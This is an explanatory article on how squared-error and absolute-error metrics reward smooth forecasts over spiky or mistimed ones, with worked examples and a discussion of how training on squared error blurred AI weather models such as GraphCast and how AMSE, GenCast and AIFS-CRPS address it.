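A timing error of one hour ruins a forecast of a one-hour spike but hardly affects a forecast of a peak that lasts all evening. Suppose a flat-topped peak rises *h* above the baseline for *m* steps, and the forecast is *d* steps late, with *d* no larger than *m*. The forecast and the actual peak then overlap except for *d* steps at each end, so the total absolute error is 2*dh*, compared with *mh* for leaving the peak out. The late forecast has the lower error if it is late by less than half the width of the peak. With hourly data, a forecast of a six-hour peak can be two hours late and still have a lower error than leaving the peak out, while a forecast of a one-hour spike has to be exactly on time to do so.

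Waves show the same effect more precisely. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, consider a wave of height *h* and frequency *k* that the forecaster places a distance *d* away from its true position. Averaged over a full cycle, the squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = h^2\left[1 - \cos(kd)\right]$$

Leaving the wave out costs *h*²/2. The shifted wave is better only if cos(*kd*) is above 0.5, which means a shift of less than one sixth of a wavelength. This is the 0.5 threshold again, because cos(*kd*) is the correlation between the two waves. (Garg and colleagues put the break-even point at about half a wavelength, but by their own formula the shifted wave would then cost four times as much as no wave.)

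The table applies the formula to daily and faster cycles, such as those in electricity use. The middle column shows the squared error when the forecast is one hour late, relative to leaving the cycle out. The last column gives the forecast height that minimizes expected squared error when the timing error is instead normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one hour.

| Length of cycle | Error if one hour late (no cycle = 1) | Best height, as a share of the real one |
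|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.07 | 97% |
| 12 hours | 0.27 | 87% |
| 6 hours | 1.00 | 58% |
| 4 hours | 2.00 | 29% |
| 3 hours | 3.00 | 11% |
| 2 hours | 4.00 | 1% |

If their timing is equally uncertain, the best forecast keeps nearly all of the daily cycle and almost none of the two-hour cycle. A sharp spike is a sum of waves of many frequencies, and the fast ones make it sharp. Shrinking them turns the spike into a low, wide bump. Weather models trained to minimise squared error produce blurred maps for this reason.

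If a forecast misplaces waves on a weather map by 50 kilometres, the formula gives a wave about 200 kilometres long, the scale of a storm system, roughly 1,300 times the squared error of an equally high wave 8,000 kilometres long. (Garg and colleagues give a factor of 1,600, using an approximation for small shifts.) Large features can still produce large errors, however. *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts* (Skok and Lledó, 2024) points out that forecasts made far enough ahead can misplace whole cyclones and fronts.

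### A low hump or no spike at all

MAE and squared error both favour smooth forecasts, but different ones. Suppose a spike of height *h* will come in one of five hours, with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent. The forecaster knows these probabilities but not the hour.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No spike | **1.00*h*** | 1.00*h*² |
| Full spike in the middle hour | 1.20*h* | 1.20*h*² |
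| *h*/5 in every hour | 1.60*h* | 0.80*h*² |
| Hump of 0.1*h*, 0.2*h*, 0.4*h*, 0.2*h*, 0.1*h* | 1.48*h* | **0.74*h*²** |

The hump has the lowest squared error because it is the conditional mean. Each hour's forecast is the height of the spike times its probability in that hour. MAE is lowest at the median, which is the base level in all five hours because no hour has more than a 50% chance of containing the spike. The best forecast under MAE therefore has no spike, even though one is certain to occur.

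MAE also switches abruptly. If the probability of the middle hour rose from 40 to 60 percent, the best forecast under MAE would jump from no spike to a full one, while the best forecast under squared error would rise only from 0.4*h* to 0.6*h*. (These differences come from the shape of the data. If the forecasts and actual values are jointly normal and have the same mean, MAE is always about 0.8 times RMSE, so the two rank forecasts identically.)

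Knowing the likely hour lowers the squared-error score only slightly here, from 0.80 for a flat line at the average to 0.74 for the hump. An evaluator with a small test set could easily rank the flat line ahead of the hump.

### Isn't the smooth forecast simply better?

The smooth forecast arguably deserves to win when nobody knows when a spike will come, because a forecaster who names the hour is pretending to know more than they do. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* gives an example. An ECMWF forecast for 24 October 2022, made six and a half days ahead, showed gales over southern and north-western France, but the next two forecasts showed weaker winds. According to ECMWF, the early forecast justified saying only that the weather would be windy and unsettled.

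ECMWF also runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the average of these runs is smoother than any single one. For the large-scale pressure pattern several kilometres up, ECMWF reports that the average does as well nine days ahead as a single run does seven days ahead. This comparison uses correlation, which doesn't change when a forecast is shrunk by a constant factor, so shrinking alone can't explain the result. Averaging removes features that differ from run to run, and these are mostly the unpredictable ones.

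For some users, the double penalty reflects a real cost. An electricity supplier might buy power hour by hour and pay the same charge for each unit too many or too few. If it buys for a peak that comes an hour late, it pays the charge twice, for having too much power in one hour and too little in the next. This supplier would be better off with forecast B than with forecast A, so MAE would rank them correctly.

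But a forecast with a lower expected error is more useful only if the user's losses resemble the metric. The losses of a household with a battery don't, as the running example showed. Haben adds that a flat line gives such a household no guidance on when to charge. The mistimed forecast is risky too, because if the battery charges during the real peak, it can make that peak higher than it would have been without a battery.

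A lower RMSE doesn't necessarily show that a forecast contains more information. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025) splits the squared error into two parts. Information error measures how far the forecast falls short of or overshoots the real departure from normal, and noise error comes from variation in the forecast that is unrelated to that departure. If a forecast varies as much as the real quantity and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the squared information error is 0.25 and the squared noise error is 0.75. Halving the forecast's departures from normal changes these to 0.56 and 0.19. The total falls from 1.00 to 0.75, even though the forecast captures less of the real departure. By this measure, ECMWF's average of many runs carries less information than a single forecast, and it scores better mainly because it contains less noise.

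Some smoothing loses no information, because a user who knows that a forecaster halved every departure can double them again. But nobody can recover a spike from a flat line, or tell from the hump in the previous table whether to expect one large spike at an uncertain hour or a gentle rise lasting all five hours. A battery owner would prepare differently for these two cases.

According to ECMWF's user guide, whether low variability is a fault depends on the forecast's purpose. It is a fault in a weather model, which should produce storms as strong as real ones, but it can be an advantage in a single forecast issued to the public. Because the average of many runs can understate the risk of extreme weather, ECMWF recommends showing it with the spread of the runs or the probability of an event such as a gale.

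## Why does the smooth forecast's advantage grow with the horizon?

A forecast that varies as much as the real series has a higher MSE than a constant once its correlation with the actual values drops below 0.5. Many forecasts have a correlation above 0.5 for the next hour but below it for next week, because the information available when the forecast is made is less relevant to later values.

### Predictable and unpredictable variation

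Let *X* stand for everything the forecaster knows at the origin, and *Y<sub>h</sub>* for the value *h* steps later. The law of total variance splits the variation of *Y<sub>h</sub>* into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y_h) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y_h \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y_h \mid X)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the predictable part. It measures how much the conditional mean varies from one origin to another, for example because a cold spell has just begun. The second term is the unpredictable part, the average variance of the outcomes that could still follow from the same *X*. It equals the MSE of the conditional mean, which is the lowest MSE any point forecast based on *X* can have.

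If the series behaves the same way over time, its total variance doesn't depend on *h*, so any growth in the unpredictable part shrinks the predictable part by the same amount. The unpredictable part can't shrink as the horizon grows, provided the forecaster uses the whole history. A forecast for Wednesday made on Monday lacks the Tuesday data that a forecast made on Tuesday would have, and losing data can't lower the best attainable MSE.

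Error can fall at longer horizons when a forecaster has limited or faulty data. A model that sees only the latest hour of a home's electricity use may do better 24 hours ahead than 12. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar reversal for noisy measurements. Suppose each true value is half the previous one plus noise with a variance of 0.1, and the meter adds an error with a variance of 1. A forecaster who applies the true equation to the latest reading has an MSE of 1.35 one step ahead and 1.19 two steps ahead, because each step halves the meter error carried into the forecast. Still, *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) describes error as typically growing with the horizon.

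The unpredictable part grows faster for some features of a series than for others. According to ECMWF, weather models currently forecast small fronts well to about two days ahead, cyclones to about four, and the longest atmospheric waves to about eight. The same happens in any series that mixes slow and fast movements. If a slow component keeps 98 percent of its value from one step to the next and a fast one keeps 50 percent, the best forecast five steps ahead retains 90 percent of the slow component and 3 percent of the fast one. Spikes are fast, so they are among the first features to disappear from the best forecast as the horizon grows.

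### A series that keeps 90 percent of its value

A simple series makes it possible to calculate all of this exactly. Each value is 0.9 times the last one plus noise:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.9\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The noise has mean 0 and variance 0.19, and is independent of everything earlier. The series then has mean 0 and variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so a constant forecast of 0 has an MSE of 1 at every step.

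For series of this type, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives a recipe for the conditional mean, which is to apply the equation again and again and leave out the noise. If the last value was 2, the forecast is 1.8 for the next step, 1.62 for the one after, 0.70 for step 10 and 0.24 for step 20. In the long run it settles at the mean of the series. The predictable part of the variance at step *h* is 0.9<sup>2*h*</sup>, so the MSE of this forecast is

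$$1 - 0.9^{2h}$$

A naive forecast that repeats the last value has a correlation of 0.9<sup>*h*</sup> with the actual value and the same variance, which gives an MSE of

$$2\,(1 - 0.9^{h})$$

The third candidate is a simulated path that starts from the last actual value and applies the full equation, with freshly drawn noise at each step. On a chart, it is indistinguishable from the real series. But its noise is independent of the real noise, so its error contains both, and its MSE is exactly twice that of the conditional mean.

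| Step | Conditional mean | Last value repeated | Simulated path | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.19** | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 3 | **0.47** | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | **0.57** | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 6 | **0.72** | 0.94 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 7 | **0.77** | 1.04 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 12 | **0.92** | 1.44 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 24 | **0.99** | 1.84 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The simulated path has a higher MSE than a constant from step 4 onwards, and the repeated last value does from step 7, because their correlations with the actual value (0.9<sup>2*h*</sup> and 0.9<sup>*h*</sup>) fall below 0.5 at those steps. Both MSEs level off at 2. The conditional mean never does worse than the constant, but only because it gradually becomes one, as its standard deviation across origins falls from 0.90 at step 1 to 0.28 at step 12 and 0.08 at step 24.

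The factor of two also appears in practice. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model of the global atmosphere, compares single runs with the average of nine runs. In theory, a single run should have 1.34 times the RMSE of that average (slightly less than √2, since nine runs only approximate the conditional mean). Five days ahead, the reported ratio is between 1.33 and 1.35 for every variable. The single run has the higher error even though it is realistic and nothing is wrong with it.

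These formulas don't require the noise to be bell-shaped. If the noise is close to zero at most steps, with an occasional large jump, the series consists of sudden spikes that fade by 10 percent per step. The conditional mean follows each past spike as it fades but never contains a new one, because a new jump is equally unlikely at every step and adds only its average to the forecast.

As the horizon grows, even a perfect model appears to exaggerate, because of regression to the mean. ECMWF's user guide describes this effect and calls it a false systematic error. In the worked series, when a simulated path reaches 2 at step 4, the actual value averages only 0.86, and when it reaches −2, the actual value averages −0.86. Someone who plots the errors against the forecasts will see that high forecasts are too high on average and low forecasts too low, and may wrongly conclude that the model needs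 correcting.

### How one average hides the crossover

Most comparisons report a single score for the whole horizon. For the worked series, the MSE averaged over the first 6, 12 or 24 steps is as follows.

| Steps in the average | Conditional mean | Last value repeated | Simulated path | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | **0.49** | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 12 | **0.67** | 0.92 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
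| 1 to 24 | **0.82** | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

Averaged over 12 steps, the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, scores slightly better than a constant, although it is far better for the first six steps and worse for the last six. Over 24 steps the constant scores better, and a reader who saw only that score might discard the naive forecast even for the next hour, where its MSE is a fifth of the constant's. The simulated path has a lower average error than the constant over six steps, even though it does worse at three of them.

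A forecaster who knew about the crossover could repeat the last value for six steps and then switch to the constant. This would give an average MSE of 0.80 over 12 steps, lower than either forecast alone.

Averaging the error over a long horizon also gives little weight to the early steps, where spikes are still predictable. Halving the conditional mean's MSE at step 1 would greatly help anyone who needs the next value, but it would lower the 24-step average by only about half a percent. Researchers can lower that average more by improving the later steps, where the best forecast is nearly flat.

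*Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) avoids the problem by testing each lead time separately. It counts a forecast as useful only at lead times where the forecast has a lower RMSE than both the last observed state and the long-run average. In the worked series, the last value is harder to beat up to step 6, and the average is harder to beat from step 7.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

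How a model produces its later steps also affects how smooth they are. A recursive forecast comes from a model that predicts one step ahead. The forecaster feeds each prediction back in as if it were an actual value, and repeats this until the end of the horizon. A direct forecast goes from the actual history to step *h* without using the predictions in between, either with a separate model for each step or with one model that outputs all the steps at once. (Wolff and colleagues reserve "direct" for separate models and call the other approach multi-step.)

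With squared error as its training loss, a direct model for step 20 aims at the conditional mean for step 20, and it learns from the data how much to shrink. A recursive model learns only from errors one step ahead. If its equation is exactly right, the result is the same. Suppose, though, that someone estimates the coefficient of the worked series as 0.95 instead of 0.9. One step ahead, this raises the MSE by only 1.3 percent. At step 20 the forecast has three times the spread it should have, and its MSE is 1.04, worse than a constant. (A coefficient that is too low makes the later steps too smooth instead.)

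Direct models avoid this compounding but need more data. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) points out that a direct model's number of parameters grows with the horizon, while a recursive model reuses the same parameters at every step.

Forecasters have often summed up the choice as more bias with recursion and more variance with direct models. Green and colleagues show that the first half of this isn't generally true. Take a linear model that predicts the next value as *b*<sub>1</sub> times the last value plus *b*<sub>2</sub> times the one before. Applying it twice gives a two-step forecast with the coefficients

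$$b_1^2 + b_2 \quad \text{and} \quad b_1 b_2$$

Any pair of direct two-step coefficients can take this form, because the matching *b*<sub>1</sub> is the solution of a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. So the best recursive model is as good as the best direct one here. With nonlinear models, either can be better. Applying a model with a product term twice creates squared and cubic terms that a direct model of the same form lacks, and whether these help depends on the data. One test used very small neural networks to forecast electricity-transformer measurements two steps ahead. The recursive version had lower average error than the direct one, but its error varied more between training runs.

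Direct forecasts have mostly done better than recursive ones at longer horizons. Wolff and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions, varying only how the networks produced later steps. On hourly data with a horizon of 48, the RMSE of the recursive versions was 68 to 100 percent of a naive forecast's, compared with 18 to 49 percent for networks that output all steps at once. Recursion sometimes did better at short horizons. On yearly data from the M4 competition, where the horizon is at most six steps, one of the four networks had its lowest error with recursion.

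### Accuracy against realistic spread

These comparisons use RMSE, which favors forecasts that shrink toward the mean. *Expectations vs. Realities* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) examines what the forecasts with the lowest RMSE give up. It defines a conditional uncertainty gap as the share of total variance that is unpredictable. The gap is 0 when the past determines the future and 1 when the past does not help predict it. In the worked series, the gap is 0.19 at step 1 and 0.92 at step 12.

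Their theorem concerns deterministic forecasts, meaning those that always give the same number for the same *X*. Whenever the gap is above zero, no such forecast can both have the lowest possible MSE and match the distribution of the actual values at that step. The proof is short:

1. Only the conditional mean has the lowest MSE.
2. By the law of total variance, the variance of the conditional mean equals that of the actual values minus the unpredictable part. It is therefore too small, and the two distributions differ.
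3. A forecast that does match the distribution has the full variance, so it isn't the conditional mean, and its MSE is higher.

The argument doesn't depend on the type of model, so a larger network or more training data can't get around it. Adding random variation to the conditional mean doesn't help either, because it raises the expected MSE.

The size of the penalty follows from the MSE formula in the previous section. If *r* is the correlation between the conditional mean and the actual values, the most accurate forecast with the full variance is the conditional mean's departures from average divided by *r*. Its MSE is higher by

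$$2(1-r) - (1-r^2) = (1-r)^2$$

In the worked series, dividing the conditional mean by its correlation of 0.9<sup>*h*</sup> gives the last value, which is the naive forecast. The naive forecast is therefore the most accurate forecast with a realistic spread, and its distribution matches that of the actual values exactly at every step. But from any single origin it is a flat line, so a realistic spread across origins doesn't mean that any one forecast looks like the real series or contains a spike.

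Green and colleagues measured the match with the Wasserstein distance. With equal numbers of forecasts and actual values, this means sorting both lists, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. Suppose the eight steps of the running example were eight separate forecasts for the same horizon. Forecast A would have a distance of 0, because it contains the same eight numbers as the actual values, and forecast B would have a distance of 2.49. Any other ordering of A's numbers would also have a distance of 0, because the distance measures whether a model predicts spikes of the right size as often as they occur, not whether it predicts them at the right time.

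The first experiment used the Mackey–Glass equation, which describes a feedback system that oscillates irregularly, with random noise added at each step. Because the researchers knew the equation, they could simulate 1,000 possible futures from each origin and estimate the gap directly. In one setting the gap was 0.05 at step 20, 0.57 at step 100 and 0.87 at step 200. At step 20 the model with the lowest MSE also had nearly the best match. By step 200 the models formed a frontier from accurate but overly smooth forecasts to realistic but less accurate ones.

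The second experiment covered nine real datasets on electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. It used seven series from each and forecast 200 steps ahead, giving 9 × 7 × 200 = 12,600 comparisons. For each one, Green and colleagues found the model with the lowest MSE, then looked for a better distributional match among models with an MSE up to 5 percent higher. The median improvement in the match was 17.3 percent. The percentage improvement exceeded the percentage increase in MSE in a median of only 30.6 percent of cases.

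Both figures can be right only if the median gain covers just some of the comparisons. If it covered all of them, a median gain of 17.3 percent would exceed a loss of at most 5 percent at least half the time. Many comparisons probably had no nearly tied model with a better match. The pattern is clear in one traffic dataset, where the median gain was 27.7 percent but the success rate was 13.2 percent.

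The results also depend on the measure of realism. Dynamic time warping, which takes order into account, compares sequences after stretching or compressing them in time. With this measure, the median gain falls to 7 percent, and the gain exceeds the corresponding loss in 10 percent of cases. This much weaker result is the more relevant one for someone who cares about the shape of a particular day.

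Another reservation is that most of the models were simple and used only the last 20 values. In hourly data that is less than a day, so their input didn't include the same hour of the previous day, and the future appeared less predictable than it needed to be. But short histories don't fully explain the trade-off. Green and colleagues repeated the analysis with Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model from Amazon, using 512 past values and a horizon of up to 50 steps. The median gains were between 8 and 25 percent, and the gains exceeded the accompanying losses in 32 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

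The table shows how often each type of forecast had the lowest MSE or the best match by Wasserstein distance. The first three rows cover forecasts that aim at a single best number, and the last row covers single random draws from a predicted distribution.

| Type of forecast | Lowest MSE | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct point forecast | **60%** | 6% |
| Recursive point forecast | 19% | 39% |
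| Mean of a direct predicted distribution | 19% | 2% |
| One draw from a direct predicted distribution | 0% | **49%** |

These averages include the synthetic system. On the nine real datasets alone, direct point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 62 percent of comparisons. That share was 98 percent on one traffic dataset but only 28 percent on exchange rates, where recursive ones led with 38 percent. Green and colleagues still treat MSE as the main criterion and would use realism only to choose among nearly tied models.

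### When the extra variation is only noise

A forecast can also vary more than its information justifies. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) studies the extreme case of a price whose changes are unpredictable. The expected price at every future step is then today's price, so the forecast with the lowest MSE is a flat line at that value. A flat forecast from a neural network is therefore correct for such a price under squared error, though researchers have often attributed flat forecasts to a failure of the model or a shortage of data.

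Andreoletti then proves that a very flexible model can have a much higher MSE than a nearly flat forecast. The model in the proof finds the stretch of past data most similar to the present and copies whatever came next. If σ² is the average variance of the unpredictable change over the horizon, a nearly flat forecast has an MSE only slightly above σ². The copying model's error contains both the new noise and the old noise it copied. The two are independent, so their variances add up and the MSE is at least 2σ².

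The experiment used the euro–dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds on about 1,160 afternoons between the end of 2020 and July 2025. PatchTST, a transformer designed for time series, predicted the next 30 values from the previous 451. The benchmark simply multiplied the last price by one fitted number. On the test days, the transformer's average squared error was 1.71 times the benchmark's, and its error was higher on about 92 percent of afternoons. (Andreoletti's text calls the first figure "nearly three times", which doesn't fit the ratio.)

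The result fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that wiggles caused all of the extra error. Andreoletti compared only total errors, and a smooth forecast at slightly the wrong level would also score badly. The transformer also had only 811 afternoons to learn from, and Andreoletti's argument implies that a flexible model should move towards the flat forecast as its training data grow.

The same caution applies to spikes. A chart of the naive 12-step-ahead forecast shows every spike at its full height, 12 steps late. When the chart covers several months, the forecast and actual values seem to move together, although the forecast didn't predict any of the spikes.

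An evaluator can check for this by comparing the spiky forecast with a smooth one. Let *m* be the smooth forecast and *w* the extra movement that the spiky forecast adds to it. Then

$$E(Y-m-w)^2 = E(Y-m)^2 + E(w^2) - 2\,E[w(Y-m)]$$

If the extra movement is unrelated to the smooth forecast's errors, the last term is zero and the MSE rises by the average of *w*². The spiky forecast has the lower MSE only if the last term is larger than that average. Equivalently, a line through the origin, fitted to the smooth forecast's errors as a function of *w*, must have a slope above 0.5. A slope between 0 and 0.5 means that the extra movement contains some information but is too large. Pure noise would produce a slope near 0.

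But a good forecast with bad timing can also have a slope near 0. In the running example, forecast A has a slope of 0.01 when forecast B is used as the smooth forecast. To tell such a forecast from noise, an evaluator would need many predicted spikes and a check of whether real spikes occur close to them more often than expected by chance.

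## How did squared error blur AI weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting is the best-documented case of smoothing because researchers used squared error both to train AI weather models and to rank them. Traditional forecasts use physical models that solve equations for the movement of air and heat, and the storms they produce are as sharp on day ten as on day one. The first successful AI models instead learned from decades of past weather. Training adjusted them to reduce squared error, and one way to reduce it was to flatten features whose location they couldn't predict.

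### How GraphCast learned to blur

One example is Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, on a grid with points about 28 km apart, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Each prediction is fed back in to make the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

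However, Lam and colleagues averaged the squared error over a chain of forecasts during training, and lengthened the chain from one to 12 steps, or three days.

Subich and colleagues tracked temperature waves about 400 km long in forecasts from a coarser version of GraphCast as it trained. They measured the height of the forecast waves relative to the real ones, and the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and real waves. Squared error is lowest when these two measures are equal, and after a short initial adjustment they stayed close throughout training. The network first flattened the waves, then restored part of their height as it learned to predict their positions. When training moved on to longer chains of forecast steps, the waves in the later steps became flatter.

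Small features become unpredictable first, so the blur spreads to larger ones as the forecast goes on. In five-day forecasts, the standard GraphCast lost a quarter of the energy in waves about 1,250 km long, some 45 times the grid spacing. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height, so these waves were about 13 percent too low. Shorter waves generally lost more energy.

An overall measure of variation can hide this. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites a finding that GraphCast's ten-day forecast has only 7 percent less activity than the real atmosphere, which makes GraphCast one of the least blurred AI models. Both findings can be true because, as Lam and colleagues note, short waves contribute little to total variation.

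The blur doesn't depend on the type of network. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models of very different designs and found missing energy at short wavelengths in every design trained on squared error. Training on single steps doesn't reliably prevent it either. *HRRRCast* (2025), a paper on a regional model, describes a network trained only on one-hour forecasts that blurred quickly, because a six-hour forecast passed through it six times. Versions of GraphCast trained on shorter chains of forecast steps were sharper but had larger errors at long lead times. Blurring their forecasts afterwards didn't close the gap, so the longer training had also improved GraphCast's forecasts in other ways.

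### Storms in the right place but too weak

Blurring does little harm to the predicted path of a tropical cyclone, because winds on a scale of thousands of kilometres steer the storm. From 18 hours to almost five days ahead, GraphCast predicted cyclone tracks significantly better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. But the storm itself is much smaller, so blurring makes it too weak in the forecast. Subich and colleagues show a five-day GraphCast forecast of Hurricane Ian, from September 2022, that placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak.

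Blurring can also distort the evaluation of cyclone track forecasts. Tracking software finds a cyclone by looking for a local minimum in air pressure, and smoothing can erase that minimum. Evaluators normally compare tracks only for storms that both models predict, so a model whose most difficult storms go undetected gets a lower average error. Lam and colleagues therefore adjusted the tracking software for GraphCast and checked that it missed about as many storms as HRES did.

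Averaging over possible wind directions is another reason forecast wind speeds are too low. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 metres per second, from either the west or the south with equal probability. The conditional mean, which is the average of the two wind vectors, has a speed of only 7.1 metres per second, although the actual speed is certain to be 10. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast's wind speeds are much too low on average.

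### Was the comparison with physical models fair?

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3 percent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that Lam and colleagues compared. Later models did even better, and *WeatherMesh-3* (2025) reports a win on 689 of 690. But it notes that HRES was not optimised for RMSE, which matters when interpreting such wins.

Blurring a physical model's forecast maps can lower their RMSE. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) reports a test of this on a five-day forecast for 5 February 2021, during Storm Darcy. A neural network that corrected the physical forecast lowered the RMSE for atmospheric moisture by 0.28 kilograms per square metre. An ordinary blurring filter, with no information about weather built in, lowered it by 0.10, more than a third as much.

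Lam and colleagues tested whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage by blurring both models as well as they could. They split each forecast map into waves of different lengths and multiplied all waves of a given length by one weight. They fitted the weights to data from 2017, separately for each variable, altitude and lead time, and then compared the blurred forecasts for 2018. If *r* is the coherence at some wavelength and *s* is the relative height of the forecast waves, the weight with the lowest squared error is

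$$b = \frac{r}{s}$$

HRES produces waves of about the right height, so *s* is close to 1 and the filter shrinks the waves by multiplying them by *r*. A model that has learned to make *s* equal to *r* gets a weight of 1, so the filter leaves its forecasts unchanged. The filter therefore gives HRES the shrinkage that GraphCast learned in training.

With both models optimally blurred, GraphCast still won on 88.0 percent of the combinations, or about 30 fewer combinations than before. Its lead generally shrank, but blurring rarely changed which model did better.

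The result rules out the simplest objection, that GraphCast won only because its maps were smoother, but it probably doesn't remove the whole advantage of blurring. Each filter is the same everywhere on Earth and on every date, whereas a neural network can smooth more where the weather is uncertain and keep detail that mountains and coastlines make predictable. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the geographical limitation, which matters most for temperatures near the ground. They also mention a possibly tougher comparison, the average of ECMWF's many physical runs, but they didn't test it. Those runs used a coarser grid than HRES, so it was unclear whether their average would beat a blurred HRES.

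### A loss that separates height from position

Subich and colleagues wanted to remove the blur while still producing a single forecast. They began by splitting the squared error by scale. Let *k* be the number of waves that fit around the globe, so that a large *k* means short waves. At each scale, *A<sub>k</sub>* is the height of the forecast waves (the square root of their energy), *B<sub>k</sub>* is the height of the real ones and *C<sub>k</sub>* is the coherence. Then

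$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[(A_k - B_k)^2 + 2A_kB_k(1 - C_k)\right]$$

The first term is an error of height. The second is an error of position, and it is zero when the forecast waves line up exactly with the real ones. The trouble is that *A<sub>k</sub>* also multiplies the position error, so a model can reduce that error by flattening its waves. The adjusted version, AMSE, changes only this multiplier:

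$$\text{AMSE} = \sum_k \left[(A_k - B_k)^2 + 2\max(A_k^2, B_k^2)(1 - C_k)\right]$$

If the forecast waves are lower than the real ones, the larger of the two squares is that of the real wave height, so flattening the forecast further no longer reduces the position error. The table shows both losses for one scale with a coherence of 0.5 and real waves of height 1.

| Height of forecast waves | MSE | AMSE |
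|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 0.50 | **0.75** | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.63 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast waves are half their real height, while AMSE is lowest when they are full height, for any coherence below 1. Once the heights are right, the model can lower its AMSE further only by placing the waves better. AMSE must treat each scale separately, because otherwise a model could make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

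Subich and colleagues continued training the public version of GraphCast with the new loss, first on single steps and finally on chains of 12. This took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They tested the retrained model on forecasts for 2022.

By their measure, the model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which it behaves realistically, improved from about 1,250 km to 160 km. The original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and this error grew with lead time. The retrained model made them about as strong as they are in ECMWF's analyses, the maps of current weather it was trained on. Storms in those analyses are somewhat weaker than observed, so part of the bias remained. Both models predicted the storms' positions equally well. High winds near the ground also became more realistic after retraining, but temperatures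 there hardly changed, because the original model had barely blurred them.

### What the extra sharpness cost

Subich and colleagues checked whether the model had only added random detail of the right size. They combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. The error of the forecasts' average barely changed, which suggests that the larger waves hadn't damaged the underlying forecast. For most variables, the group had a better CRPS, a score that grades a predicted distribution against what happened.

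Some of that improvement came from extra training rather than from the new loss. For the large-scale pressure pattern 7.5 days ahead, training GraphCast further with AMSE lowered the CRPS by 5.7 percent, but the same extra training with ordinary squared error lowered it by 4.2 percent. Training with absolute error gave the lowest CRPS in 8 of the 12 reported comparisons, including all of those for wind and humidity, but only AMSE removed the blur.

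The 1,250 km and 160 km figures are also not directly comparable, because they come from different rules. The first is the wavelength at which the original model had lost 25 percent of the energy, a threshold that Subich and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". In long forecasts, the retrained model instead has too much energy in waves shorter than about 160 km, so they used the wavelength where this excess begins. They explain that, for this model, the first rule would have been extremely sensitive to the exact threshold. The retrained model is clearly much sharper, but the figures don't show that it is exactly eight times as sharp.

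Rain forecasts benefited least, with CRPS improving slightly at long lead times and getting worse at short ones. Rain is often confined to small areas and is never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly. Sales of a spare part would pose the same problem.

Ranking by RMSE would still tend to put the retrained model below a blurred model that places its waves equally well, because squared error penalises flatter waves less.

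### Many sharp forecasts instead of one

The other solution is to produce many possible forecasts and leave any averaging to the user. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts each 12-hour step with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a weather map that fits the two previous maps. Different noise leads to a different forecast. Diffusion models like this still learn by minimising squared error, but they learn to remove noise from a partly finished map. As the map takes shape, fewer possibilities remain to average over, so the final map is sharp.

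Price and colleagues found that single GenCast forecasts contained almost the right amount of detail at every scale, both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 forecasts was blurry and resembled GraphCast's output. This is good evidence that GraphCast had learned something close to the conditional mean.

GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's set of 50 physical forecasts, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The average of GenCast's forecasts had an RMSE as good as or better than the ENS average's on 96 percent. The RMSE comparison avoids much of the fairness problem because each average combines 50 forecasts.

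Price and colleagues ran the same test on GraphCast, starting it from many slightly different conditions. It beat ENS on CRPS in only 27 percent of cases, mostly at short lead times. Its forecasts were too similar to each other, so they understated the uncertainty.

ECMWF chose a method that needs less computing than diffusion. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a network that receives random noise along with the current weather. During training, it produces two or four forecasts at a time, and the loss is a version of the CRPS. Several copies of one smooth map score worse than forecasts that differ by the right amount, so training doesn't favor blurry forecasts. The network runs once per six-hour step, while a diffusion model has to run many times.

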